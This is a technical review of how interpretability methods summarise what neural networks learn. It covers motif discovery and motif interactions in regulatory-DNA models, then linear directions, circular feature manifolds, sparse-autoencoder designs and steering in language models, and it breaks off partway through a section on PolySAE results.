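A motif's importance can depend on what else is in the sequence. Suppose A and B in the first section's two-by-two table are motifs. If half of the segments containing A come from sequences that also contain B, averaging the segments gives A an importance of 2, the same as in the additive fit, and B's influence is lost.

Averaging can also remove dependencies within a motif. As the previous section described, estrogen-related receptor alpha binds CAAGGTCA and AGGGGTCA but not CAGGGTCA. If a network had learned this and TF-MoDISco put both preferred sequences in one group, the average would make CAGGGTCA look just as good. To limit this problem, the program splits a group if it finds two subgroups whose averages have a correlation below 0.8. A sufficiently different alternative can therefore survive as a separate motif, but smaller differences are lost.

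Motif summaries also keep some information about neighbouring motifs. TF-MoDISco extends each finished motif by ten letters on either side, so a partner that always sits at the same short distance can appear in the average. *ChromBPNet* lists one such combination, GATA1–TAL1, as a single motif. If the distance varies, the partner's letters fall at different positions in different segments, and averaging blurs them. A researcher could still sort the individual segments by what lies nearby, but the motif list does not include this information.

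Spacing matters in some networks. Avsec and colleagues, who introduced BPNet in 2021, found that the protein Nanog prefers a spacing that repeats about every 10.5 letters, roughly one turn of the double helix. A list with one Nanog motif would not show this pattern.

Two exact copies of a motif can contribute different amounts to the strength of an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that increases a gene's activity, although a PWM gives both copies the same score. Evidence for this comes from DeepSTARR, a network that de Almeida and colleagues published in 2022. According to *EvoAug*, which reuses the network, it takes 249 letters of fruit fly DNA and predicts how strongly they act as an enhancer. The review *AI-Assisted Rational Design and Activity Prediction of Biological Elements* gives the correlation between predicted and measured activity as 0.74. *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory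 DNA with Deep Learning* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in earlier analyses of the network, a motif's effect depended on the letters next to it and on its distance from other motifs, and that experiments confirmed several of these dependencies.

### Measuring interactions in a trained network

Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, measured how one part of a sequence changes the importance of another. Their method, Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM), computes importance scores for a sequence, mutates one letter or motif, and computes the scores again. The interaction score is

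interaction = importance of B with A intact − importance of B with A mutated.

In the two-by-two table this is 3 − 1 = 2, which is the interaction as defined in the first section. For each mutation, the program measures the change in every other letter's importance at once, so it does not have to test each pair separately. For networks that output a probability, the method uses the log odds, which avoids interactions caused only by saturation.

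Greenside and colleagues first tested DFIM on an interaction they had planted. They made 60,000 random sequences of 200 letters and inserted the motif for the protein ELF1 into a third of them, the motif for SIX5 into another third and both into the rest. They also scattered two irrelevant motifs across all three sets. They then trained a network, which learned to pick out the sequences with both ELF1 and SIX5 with 100 percent accuracy. DFIM gave strong interaction scores only to pairs of ELF1 and SIX5 motifs.

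They then trained a network on the binding of GATA1 and TAL1, two proteins that often bind together in blood cells. Interaction scores were highest when the motifs were within 20 letters of each other, but some pairs interacted strongly up to about 70 letters apart. A separate study of genetic variants had found that mutations in GATA1 motifs affect TAL1 binding up to 75 letters away, so the long-range interactions are probably real.

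The researchers found interactions just outside a motif in a network trained on the binding of the yeast protein Cbf1 to more than a million sequences. Every sequence had the core CACGTG in the middle and five variable letters on each side. Among the 5,000 sequences that bound most strongly, a T immediately before the core interacted with an A immediately after it. The 5,000 weakest had no strong interactions. A PWM that included the flanking letters would still give that T the same score whatever came after the core.

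DFIM describes the network, and Greenside and colleagues warn that changing the architecture can change the interactions it finds. They also chose GATA1 and TAL1 knowing that the two proteins bind together, so the result does not show how common such interactions are.

### Planting motifs in random sequences

Global Importance Analysis, the method that Koo and colleagues introduced, tests a specific hypothesis about what a network has learned. A researcher inserts a pattern φ into N random sequences and averages the change in the network's output f:

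importance(φ) = (1/N) × Σ [ f(xₙ with φ) − f(xₙ) ]

The average covers many backgrounds, so the result does not depend on what surrounds the pattern in one sequence. To look for an interaction, the researcher inserts two patterns separately and then together.

Koo and colleagues tried this on ResidualBind, a network that predicts how strongly proteins bind RNA. RNA is similar to DNA but uses the letter U in place of T. Across 244 experiments, the network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.69 with the measurements, compared with 0.35 and 0.43 for two methods based on PWMs. One obvious explanation is that the network had learned interactions between binding sites.

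For the most part, it had not. When the researchers inserted one, two and three copies of UGCAUG, the motif of the protein RBFOX1, each copy raised the predicted binding by about the same amount. The top motifs of most other proteins gave similar results. But two copies contributed less if they were too close together, probably because two proteins cannot fit side by side.

The network did respond to things that a PWM leaves out. RNA can fold back on itself into a hairpin, and the motif of the protein VTS1 had a larger effect in the loop of a hairpin than in its stem. In nearly all the experiments, G and C letters near one end of the RNA also raised the predicted binding. Koo and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that the laboratory procedure may be the cause. If so, the effect of these letters is an experimental artefact, and omitting it from the motif summary does no harm.

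These results are a reason to be careful about inferring interactions from accuracy alone. *Quantifying the impact of genetic mutations on enhancer dynamics* reports that a deep network predicted enhancer activity better than a linear classifier, and takes this as evidence that the arrangement of motifs matters. That may well be true, but ResidualBind also did much better than simpler models, even though the effects of its binding sites were largely additive.

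### Clustering explanations across mutated sequences

A researcher has to suspect an interaction before testing it with Global Importance Analysis. Seitz and colleagues' method, SEAM, instead searches for any change in how a network responds to one region of DNA. It typically makes 100,000 copies of the region, each with about 10 percent of its letters mutated, and computes importance scores for every copy. It then groups copies with similar scores and identifies the mutations each group shares.

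TF-MoDISco clusters short segments from unrelated parts of the genome, while SEAM clusters the scores for one whole region across mutated copies of it. Because these copies are already aligned, averaging within a group preserves the order of the motifs and the distances between them.

Seitz and colleagues applied SEAM to a network that predicts where and in which direction cells begin to copy a gene into RNA. SEAM found two mutations near the start of the gene PIK3R3 that together raised the predicted activity and reversed its direction. Either mutation alone had little effect, but the pair created a motif called a CAAT box, and a nearby motif that had not affected the prediction before became important. Importance scores for the original sequence could not have revealed this, because neither letter mattered much until both had changed.

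SEAM also separated the scores into motifs, which mutations easily disrupted, and a diffuse background that hardly changed. The background was similar in networks trained on two different kinds of measurement, so it probably reflects some real property of the DNA, but a motif list would omit it.

Seitz and colleagues acknowledge that SEAM can miss complex interactions because the importance scores it relies on are additive. They also ran it directly on protein binding microarray data for Zfp187, one of the mouse proteins from the previous section, and recovered both the main and secondary motifs. This is weak support for the secondary motif, because the analysis used scores for eight-letter sequences, the kind of score that Zhao and Stormo had criticized as distorted.

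### How often do motifs interact in cells?

The interactions a network learns may not match those in a cell. In *Massively parallel binding assay (MPBA) reveals limited transcription factor binding cooperativity*, Lang, Brodsky and colleagues (2024) measured interactions directly in living yeast. They chose 68 regulatory regions, each 164 letters long and containing several motifs, and made versions with every combination of intact and mutated motifs. They attached a DNA-cutting enzyme to the protein under study, switched the enzyme on briefly, and counted the sequences that remained uncut. Sequences the protein had bound were more likely to be cut and therefore missing from the count.

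If a protein occupies one motif with probability a and another with probability b, and the two are independent, the chance that it occupies at least one is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

Two motifs with 50 percent occupancy each should therefore give 75 percent together. Lang and colleagues counted anything above the expected value as cooperation. Adding the two occupancies would instead give an expected value of 100 percent, and 75 percent would look like interference, so the choice of scale matters here as it did for PWMs.

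Only 36 of 1,917 motif pairs raised occupancy more than 10 percentage points above the expected value. Many of the pairs had little effect on binding, but even among the 606 that contributed substantially, 589 were independent. The method could detect cooperation. The proteins Ste12 and Tec1, which are known to bind as a pair, occupied two of the regions strongly only when both motifs were intact.

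This is good evidence that a list of separate motifs describes most binding in yeast reasonably well. Lang and colleagues chose regions where several proteins bind, which should have made cooperation easier to find. However, yeast has a compact genome and simpler regulation than animals do, and Lang and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to more complex organisms. The experiment also measured binding, whereas DeepSTARR predicts enhancer activity, and motifs could interact after the proteins have bound.

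Lang and colleagues changed only one letter in each motif, so they did not test for interactions between letters in and around a motif. Their results are compatible with the interactions that Greenside and colleagues found around the Cbf1 core, also in yeast. Motifs may act independently of each other even when the letters within or beside each motif interact.

### Training a network so that its filters are motifs

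Researchers can design a network to be easier to read instead of interpreting it after training. *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) introduces ARGMINN, a network in which each filter should learn one complete motif. Training adds a penalty whenever two filters respond to the same letters. Filters can still share letters if this improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, but training strongly favors assigning each motif to a single filter. A second penalty keeps the filters' entries small, so that unimportant ones shrink towards zero.

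The later layers use attention, which assigns a weight to each position in the sequence. In an ordinary network, each attention layer works on the output of the one before, so it becomes hard to tell which motif a position represents. In ARGMINN, every attention layer takes the filter scores directly as input, so a high attention weight indicates a particular motif at a particular position.

Tseng and colleagues compared the motifs with known ones. ARGMINN generally missed fewer known motifs than TF-MoDISco or the filters of an ordinary network, and it found fewer duplicates. In a network trained on the protein REST, the attention weights also showed that the two halves of its motif occur either next to each other or about 9 to 14 letters apart. Averaging tends to blur this kind of variable spacing.

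An earlier design, ExplaiNN, also gave each filter its own small network, but it added up their outputs, so it could not represent interactions between motifs. ARGMINN's later layers combine information from several motifs, so it can represent these interactions. But each filter is still an additive table. If two letters in a motif depend on each other, the network has to represent the dependency with more than one filter or in a later layer, and no single filter will show it. ARGMINN also requires training a new network, so it cannot be used to explain an existing one.

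### Matching sparse autoencoder latents to known motifs

Researchers have begun to apply sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they also use on language models, to existing DNA networks. Borzoi, which Linder, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Predicting RNA-seq coverage from DNA sequence as a unifying model*, predicts how much RNA different tissues produce from a stretch of DNA. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* applies SAEs to Borzoi's early convolutional layers. Motif-finding software then summarized the latents as PWMs, and hundreds of these matched the known binding sites of proteins.

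An SAE latent can combine information from many filters, which avoids the problem of reading filters one at a time. But a PWM of the sequences that activate the latent still averages over them, so it loses the same information as before. Studying early layers also limits what researchers can find, because these layers cover only short stretches of DNA. They are useful for finding motifs but poorly suited to finding relationships between distant motifs.

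Researchers can also compare latents with other kinds of annotation. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, for 42 of 55 concepts, latents from Evo2, a language model trained on DNA, matched human genomic annotations better than the model's raw activations did. *Decode-gLM* reports that another DNA model had a latent for a viral enhancer, even though the model's developers had excluded viral genomes from its training data. The researchers traced the latent to viral DNA that had contaminated the reference databases.

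They could recognize the enhancer because biologists had already described it. A latent for something unknown has no existing description to match. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) gives a sense of how many latents this may affect, although it studied Geneformer, which models gene activity in single cells and not DNA sequence. Of 82,525 active latents, about 52 percent had a significant match in at least one of five biological databases. The other 48 percent could represent undiscovered biology, combinations the databases don't list, or nothing meaningful, and matching can't distinguish between these.

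A match can also be wrong. In *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, Ali (2026) trained SAEs on two DNA language models and found that simple matching against PWMs produced hundreds of false matches, mainly because of repetitive DNA and the proportion of G and C letters. For instance, a latent that responds to any DNA rich in G and C will often be active at GGGCGG, the motif of the protein SP1, even if it has nothing to do with SP1. Ali therefore compared sequences with similar composition and checked the latents against measurements of where proteins bind.

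Ali then removed individual latents' directions from the models' activations and measured how the predictions changed. For each of three proteins in each model, 7 to 14 of the 15 latents tested had the expected effect. Randomly chosen latents and latents chosen with scrambled binding data did not have this effect.

The latents that passed represented binding in particular cell types, not just the presence of a motif. A protein may bind one copy of its motif but not an identical copy elsewhere in the genome. A PWM gives both copies the same score, so labeling one of these latents with a PWM would leave out the difference between bound and unbound sites, which Ali's tests showed the models were using.

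## Can single directions describe curved features?

For language models, the usual counterpart of a motif table is a direction. The case for using directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis, a name researchers use for several different claims. A feature can satisfy one of these claims while violating another.

### Adding features and reading them out

Garg and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the claim that features add up. For m features with strengths z and directions a, the activation is

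x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ.

Linear accessibility is the claim that every feature i has another vector bᵢ, called a probe, for which the dot product bᵢ · x recovers the feature's strength zᵢ to within a small error.

Even if a model stores each feature as a direction, linear probes may not be able to read the features exactly. Suppose an activation has only two numbers but has to store three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5 instead of 1, 0 and 0. Other linear probes cannot remove all the error, because linear measurements of two numbers cannot give three independent values. But if only one feature is ever active at a time, a nonlinear rule can recover it exactly by finding which direction the activation points along and ignoring the other two.

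Garg and colleagues calculated how many numbers an activation needs when k of its m features are active at once. With nonlinear reading, a number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough, a classical result. Linear reading that works for every combination of features needs a number that grows roughly with the square of k. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that about k log m numbers are enough for a typical combination if the directions are random. Vompa also notes that a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) reads its latents in a single, essentially linear step, so it could miss features that a model packs too densely for linear reading.

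In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. A single clear exception refutes the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, and Lee and colleagues question whether it deserves to be called a hypothesis.

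### The case for directions

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic popularized the hypothesis in 2022. One of their arguments is that linear features are easy for a network to use. A typical layer starts with a linear function, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linear feature in one step. Lee and colleagues counted 2 papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method.

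Barez and colleagues list three kinds of evidence for the weaker version of the hypothesis: linear probes work for many models and concepts, steering along one direction changes a model's behaviour in the intended way, and SAEs find large numbers of interpretable latents. They conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. Some researchers have also derived linear structure from the way models predict the next token, but Lee and colleagues point out that these proofs cover only a model's last layer.

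Probes can also fail on features that are linear. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer, trained on moves in the board game Othello, that Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent. The model did represent the board linearly, but the first probes were trained to predict the wrong feature.

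Probes, steering vectors and SAEs all work with directions, so their success shows that directions capture something about a feature, though not necessarily its whole structure.

### Seven days on a circle

Take the weekday circle from the first section, with the days evenly spaced and a radius of 1. Neighbouring days are then 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. The table gives each day's score along the direction through Monday, and along a second direction at right angles to it:

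| Day | Monday's direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| **Monday** | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| **Tuesday** | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| **Wednesday** | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| **Thursday** | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| **Friday** | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| **Saturday** | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| **Sunday** | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62 on Monday's direction, so they cannot be distinguished by that score alone. Turning the direction 10 degrees towards Tuesday gives them different scores, but the days then rank, from highest to lowest, Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday.

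Monday's direction still detects Monday perfectly, since no other day scores above 0.8. If a researcher trained a probe for each day, all seven would work. The researcher would naturally conclude that the model has seven ordinary linear features, and the probes' accuracy would not reveal the circle.

With both directions, every day has a distinct pair of scores and the circle is visible. A circular feature therefore contradicts the idea that features are one-dimensional, but it is compatible with the idea that features add together. The circle lies in a plane, and a model can add a point in that plane to the rest of the activation.

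### Finding circles in language models

Any two directions define a plane, so researchers need a way to tell a real two-dimensional feature from two unrelated ones. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and breeds of dog might never occur together. A circle is not reducible, because its two coordinates occur together and each limits the other. For example, a day that scores 1 on the first direction has to score 0 on the second.

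Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for irreducible features. They expected an SAE to spread many latents around a circle instead of using the plane's two axes, because training penalizes active latents. In the weekday example, four latents, one for each direction along the two axes, can rebuild all seven days, but their strengths sum to 1.27 on average, whereas the sum is always 1 with one latent per day.

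The researchers therefore grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, a newer open model, they found days and months. They also scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by how irreducible each looked. The three circular groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, so the score helped find them, but some higher-ranked groups had no such obvious interpretation.

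To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. The researchers then moved the starting day's activation to a different day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The plane evidently contained nearly all the information about the starting day that these models used.

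The circles can also represent times between the named days. In Mistral, describing a day as "very early" moved its activation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next one. However, a model can have a circle without being able to do the task. GPT-2 had the weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly.

Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable features of this kind. They may have failed to recognize some, the features may have more than two dimensions, their grouping method may be too weak, or there may not be many. Days and months are unusually cyclical concepts, so these examples do not show how often a single direction would be inadequate.

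A circle can also form from one-dimensional features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Each word was either present or absent, so every feature was one-dimensional by design. When the network had to compress the 10,000 values into 1,000 numbers, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle. Months that are close together in the year tend to appear in the same passages, and the network compressed them by giving them similar directions. "Christmas" lined up with December, so the presence of one helped the network reconstruct the other.

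This explanation of how a circle might arise is compatible with Engels and colleagues' evidence that models use one, but it changes what a list of directions leaves out. If months are twelve separate features in a useful arrangement, twelve latents describe all of them and the list omits only the angles between them, whereas if the month is one feature with twelve values, the list splits that feature into pieces.

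### The shapes that SAE designs assume

SAE designs differ mainly in how they decide which latents are active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that each design works best for concepts with a particular shape. In the standard design, a latent responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU SAEs, which ignore weak responses, have the same kind of boundary, so both designs suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from all the others.

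TopK SAEs keep only the k latents with the highest scores, so whether a latent is active depends on the scores of the others. This gives the region where a latent is active a more flexible shape, but TopK SAEs suit concepts that point in different directions and all need the same number of latents.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. A straight line could separate a cluster far from the origin, but not one near the origin, because other clusters lay beyond it. The researchers measured how well the best latents matched each cluster with an F1 score, which is 1 when a latent is active on every point in the cluster and nowhere else. Standard and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a separable cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK SAEs did somewhat poorly on both.

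In another test, each of five concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80 percent of a concept's variance only when k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions. No single value of k suits both a 6-dimensional concept and a 126-dimensional one.

Several latents together can sometimes isolate a cluster that no single latent can. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows when standard SAEs can do this. The region where all the latents in a group are active can contain one cluster and exclude the others, even if they surround it. But this region never has holes or dents. If the seven weekdays formed a ring around some other concept, no such region could include all the days and exclude the concept in the middle. These results describe what an SAE could represent in principle, and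 training might not find a solution even when one exists.

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, an alternative whose latents respond to activations near particular points instead of those beyond a boundary. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, but its tests used concepts that exclude one another, whereas a language model's activation usually combines many features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) proved that such combinations are a serious problem for any SAE based on points. If an activation contains both a weekday and a month, each point must represent one combination, such as Monday and March. Covering every combination would take 84 points, while an SAE based on directions could use 7 directions for the days and 12 for the months. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE explained only about 62 percent of the variance.

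### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues replaced the directions in the linear representation hypothesis with shapes. A feature manifold is a low-dimensional curved shape along which a concept's values lie, such as the weekday circle. In their model, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds, an activation is

x = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

where each p is a point on the manifold of one active feature. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the ordinary hypothesis. Features still add up, but a feature's values no longer have to lie along one direction. Bhalla and colleagues present the model as a way to study SAEs precisely, without claiming that real networks follow it.

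They distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a manifold. It captures the manifold if the same small group of latents rebuilds every point on it, using no more latents than the shape has dimensions. A circle needs two dimensions, even though one angle is enough to specify a position on it. Otherwise the SAE tiles the manifold, meaning that different latents cover different parts. Tiling can take the form of shattering, where roughly one latent covers each part, or dilution, where many overlapping latents do. For a weekday circle, the possibilities would look like this:

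| | Latents active on one day | Latents used for the week | Which latents are active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capture** | The same two every day | Two | Both, always |
| **Shattering** | About one | About seven | Almost none |
| **Dilution** | Several | Many more than two | Some pairs but not others |

The researchers first built a benchmark from 48 known shapes, with six versions each of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each artificial activation had 128 numbers and was the sum of points from four of the shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active at once. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. They shattered the shapes with fewer and diluted them with more. An SAE can therefore capture curved features, but only with the right number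 of active latents, which nobody knows in advance for a real model.

Next, they studied nine concepts in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, including days, years, colours, temperatures and ages. For most of these, they used template sentences that differed mainly in the concept's value. The activations formed smooth shapes in which similar values were close together. Moving an activation along one of these shapes changed the model's output gradually. For instance, moving it towards higher temperatures shifted the output from words such as "freezing" to words such as "warm".

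The researchers trained five SAE designs on 500 million tokens and analysed those that explained more than about 85 percent of the variance. None captured the shapes compactly. The reconstruction of a shape kept improving as the researchers added latents one by one, well beyond the shape's number of dimensions. Most latents covered a limited stretch of a shape and overlapped with others. On the shape for years, some latents activated once every ten years, on a particular last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who saw only one of the last-digit latents might label it "years ending in 4" and not realise that it belonged to a timeline.

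This is good evidence that SAEs fragment the shapes Bhalla and colleagues examined, but weaker evidence that most features are curved, because the researchers chose concepts with naturally ordered values and wrote sentences to bring out that order. They also describe four of the nine shapes as lines and a fifth, for political bias, as one-dimensional. A line can still bend, but a single direction may put the values along it in roughly the right order, which is impossible for values around a circle.

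### Reading latents together

Splitting a shape across latents does not destroy it because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. Engels and colleagues found their circles in reconstructed activations. The part an SAE fails to reconstruct may contain further structure, but for these shapes the main loss comes from reading latents one at a time.

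The remedy is to find which latents belong together, which Engels and colleagues tried to do by grouping latents with similar directions. This can work for weekdays if each latent points exactly in its day's direction. Neighbouring days then have a cosine similarity of 0.62 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0), and linking each day to its neighbours groups the whole week. But the method can fail, because latents that capture a shape may be perpendicular and latents that tile it may point in quite different directions.

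Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents are active together. They recorded each latent as s = 1 if active and s = −1 if not, and fitted an Ising model, a standard tool from physics, in which the probability of a pattern of activity is proportional to

exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ measures how latents i and j are related after controlling for all the other latents. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Captured shapes produce positive values and shattered shapes produce negative ones, so the method groups latents with strong links of either sign. Dilution produces a mixture of both, which is harder to sort.

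On the benchmark, this method recovered the correct groups most clearly when about 8 to 16 latents were active. In Llama, the researchers compared five measures of similarity on colours, days and temperatures. The Ising model separated the three concepts well, as did measuring how often one latent was active when another was, but similarity of direction failed to separate them. This test was small, with only three latents per concept. When the researchers applied the Ising method without specifying concepts in advance, they found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They still regard grouping as a workaround, because many latents respond to several things and blur the pattern.

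### Unstable dictionaries and brittle steering

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved features could explain some known problems with SAEs. One is that SAEs trained on the same data often learn different latents, which makes it hard to regard any particular latent as a real part of the model. If a feature is a smooth curve, an SAE can divide it in many equally good ways, so two SAEs could learn different latents for the same feature.

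They tested this by comparing SAEs of different designs. The latents' directions matched only weakly, and so did their activity on random text. But on activations from a known shape, each SAE's latents, taken together, described positions on the shape in closely matching ways. This supports the explanation for the shapes they tested. The evidence is more convincing for temperatures or colours, which have no natural boundaries, than for the days of the week, where there are seven obvious places for latents. The test does not show how much of the SAEs' disagreement on ordinary text comes from curved features.

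Steering with a single latent also often has weak or unpredictable effects. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that pushing along one direction moves the activation off the curve, into a region the model rarely encounters. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this idea with weekday questions in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a curve through the seven averages. They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

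The model's preferred answer passed through the days in order along the curve but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. In some experiments, unrelated words became more likely than any single expected answer partway along the straight line. On a measure of how much the outputs differed from the model's normal ones, the straight path scored 0.93 and the curved path 0.34. Months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages gave similar results.

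On the weekday circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes near the centre, where no day is strongly represented. Halfway along, the activation is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre. The straight line starts and ends at the same points as the path around the circle, so it is adequate for replacing Monday with Thursday outright. It causes problems when a researcher wants a small or partial change, or does not know where to stop.

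*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) attributes steering failures to crowding, which could cause them even if every feature were straight. Three independent concepts cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions, so changing one also changes the others. Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments are good evidence for curvature in concepts with ordered values, but they do not explain failures with concepts that have no known curve.

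### Features stored at different scales

A circle has a plane to itself, so a researcher can isolate it by using two directions instead of one. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found features that do not have separate planes. They trained small recurrent networks to memorize and repeat up to nine random tokens. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and update a single list of numbers.

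The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 numbers in their hidden state, stored tokens from different positions in the same dimensions but at different scales. This is roughly how the number 37 combines 3 times ten with 7, so that reading the 7 requires subtracting 30 first. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations because a reader has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

The researchers tested this by trying to swap individual tokens in the stored sequence. Swaps that assumed a separate set of directions for each position never worked in the smallest networks. Swaps that assumed the same directions at different scales worked 83 percent of the time with 48 numbers and 87 percent with 64. By Garg and colleagues' definition, the stored list is still approximately a sum of scaled vectors, one for each token. But it is not linearly accessible, because any direction that picks up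 one position also picks up the others.

This is a stronger counterexample than the weekday circle, but it comes from tiny networks on an artificial task. With 512 numbers, swaps based on separate directions worked 91 percent of the time, and with 1,024 they always worked. Networks seem to use separate directions when they have room. Large language models have far more room but must also store far more, so the result does not settle whether they use onion representations for anything.

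## Do single directions hide interactions between features?

Even if every feature has its own direction, two features together can have an effect that neither has alone. A single neuron is enough to show this. Let a and b each be 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and suppose that a neuron computes

ReLU(a + b − 1)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The neuron's output is then:

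| | b absent | b present |
|---|---|---|
| **a absent** | 0 | 0 |
| **a present** | 0 | 1 |

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) uses neurons like this to build networks that compute "a and b". Testing each feature separately would show no effect on the neuron. An additive fit to all four combinations of a and b gives each feature an effect of 0.5 and explains two-thirds of the variance. But it predicts an output of 0.25 instead of 0 when only one feature is present, and it does not show that the neuron activates only when both are present.

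Directions can still describe the neuron's output. When the neuron fires, it adds its own vector to the activation, so later layers have a direction for "a and b". A list of directions would include this one but wouldn't show that the network computed it from a and b.

A network can compute combinations of features without a separate neuron for each one. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron receives a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons that receive both a and b gives a good estimate of "a and b" if few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that, with enough features, one layer can make every pair readable this way using fewer neurons than features. This includes pairs the network does not use, so finding a direction for "a and b" with a probe is not evidence that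 the model relies on it.

### A decoder that multiplies latents

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, changed how a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation. They kept the usual method of computing the strengths f but added products of strengths to the sum:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ fᵢfⱼdᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ fᵢfⱼfₖdᵢⱼₖ

The first sum is the ordinary SAE. The second, quadratic sum has a direction dᵢⱼ for each pair of latents, and the third, cubic sum has one for each set of three. Training also sets λ₂ and λ₃, which control how much the products contribute. A product is zero unless all its latents are active, so a pair's direction contributes only when both latents are active.

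The main example in the PolySAE paper is the word "Starbucks" in a passage about beer and espresso. Two PolySAE latents were active on the word, one for "star" and one for "coffee" and "tea". A standard SAE could represent Starbucks by adding "star" and "coffee", but the sum would look the same if the text were about coffee under the stars. It could instead use a separate latent for Starbucks, but that latent wouldn't show that the word combines "star" and "coffee". PolySAE can keep the two parts and add a third direction for their combination.

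The 16,384 latents form about 134 million pairs, and in GPT-2 each direction has 768 numbers. Learning a separate direction for every pair would take too many numbers and make overfitting likely, so Koromilas and colleagues gave each latent a list of 64 numbers that determines how it interacts with other latents. To find the direction for a pair, PolySAE multiplies the two lists entry by entry and uses the 64 products to weight 64 directions that all pairs share. If the lists had only two entries, say (2, 0) for "star" and (3, 1) for "coffee", the products would be (6, 0), and the pair would use only the first shared direction. Sets of three latents work the same way. For GPT-2, this adds about 690,000 numbers to an SAE with 25 million, an increase of less than 3 percent.

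This makes the method practical to compute but limits what it can express. Two latents with similar lists must interact with "coffee" in similar ways. The sums also include each latent multiplied by itself, so a latent's contribution can change nonlinearly as it gets stronger. That could help with curved features, so any improvement from the extra terms might not come from interactions between different latents.

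### What the PolySAE tests show

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with standard SAEs on four models (GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B), using three SAE designs for each. They tested how well a single latent could classify text, such as by a person's profession or a reviewer's opinion. For each task, they chose the latent whose average strength differed most between the classes. PolySAE raised the average F1 score by about 8 percentage points. The gain was about 12 points on GPT-2, the smallest model, and about 3 on Gemma, the largest.

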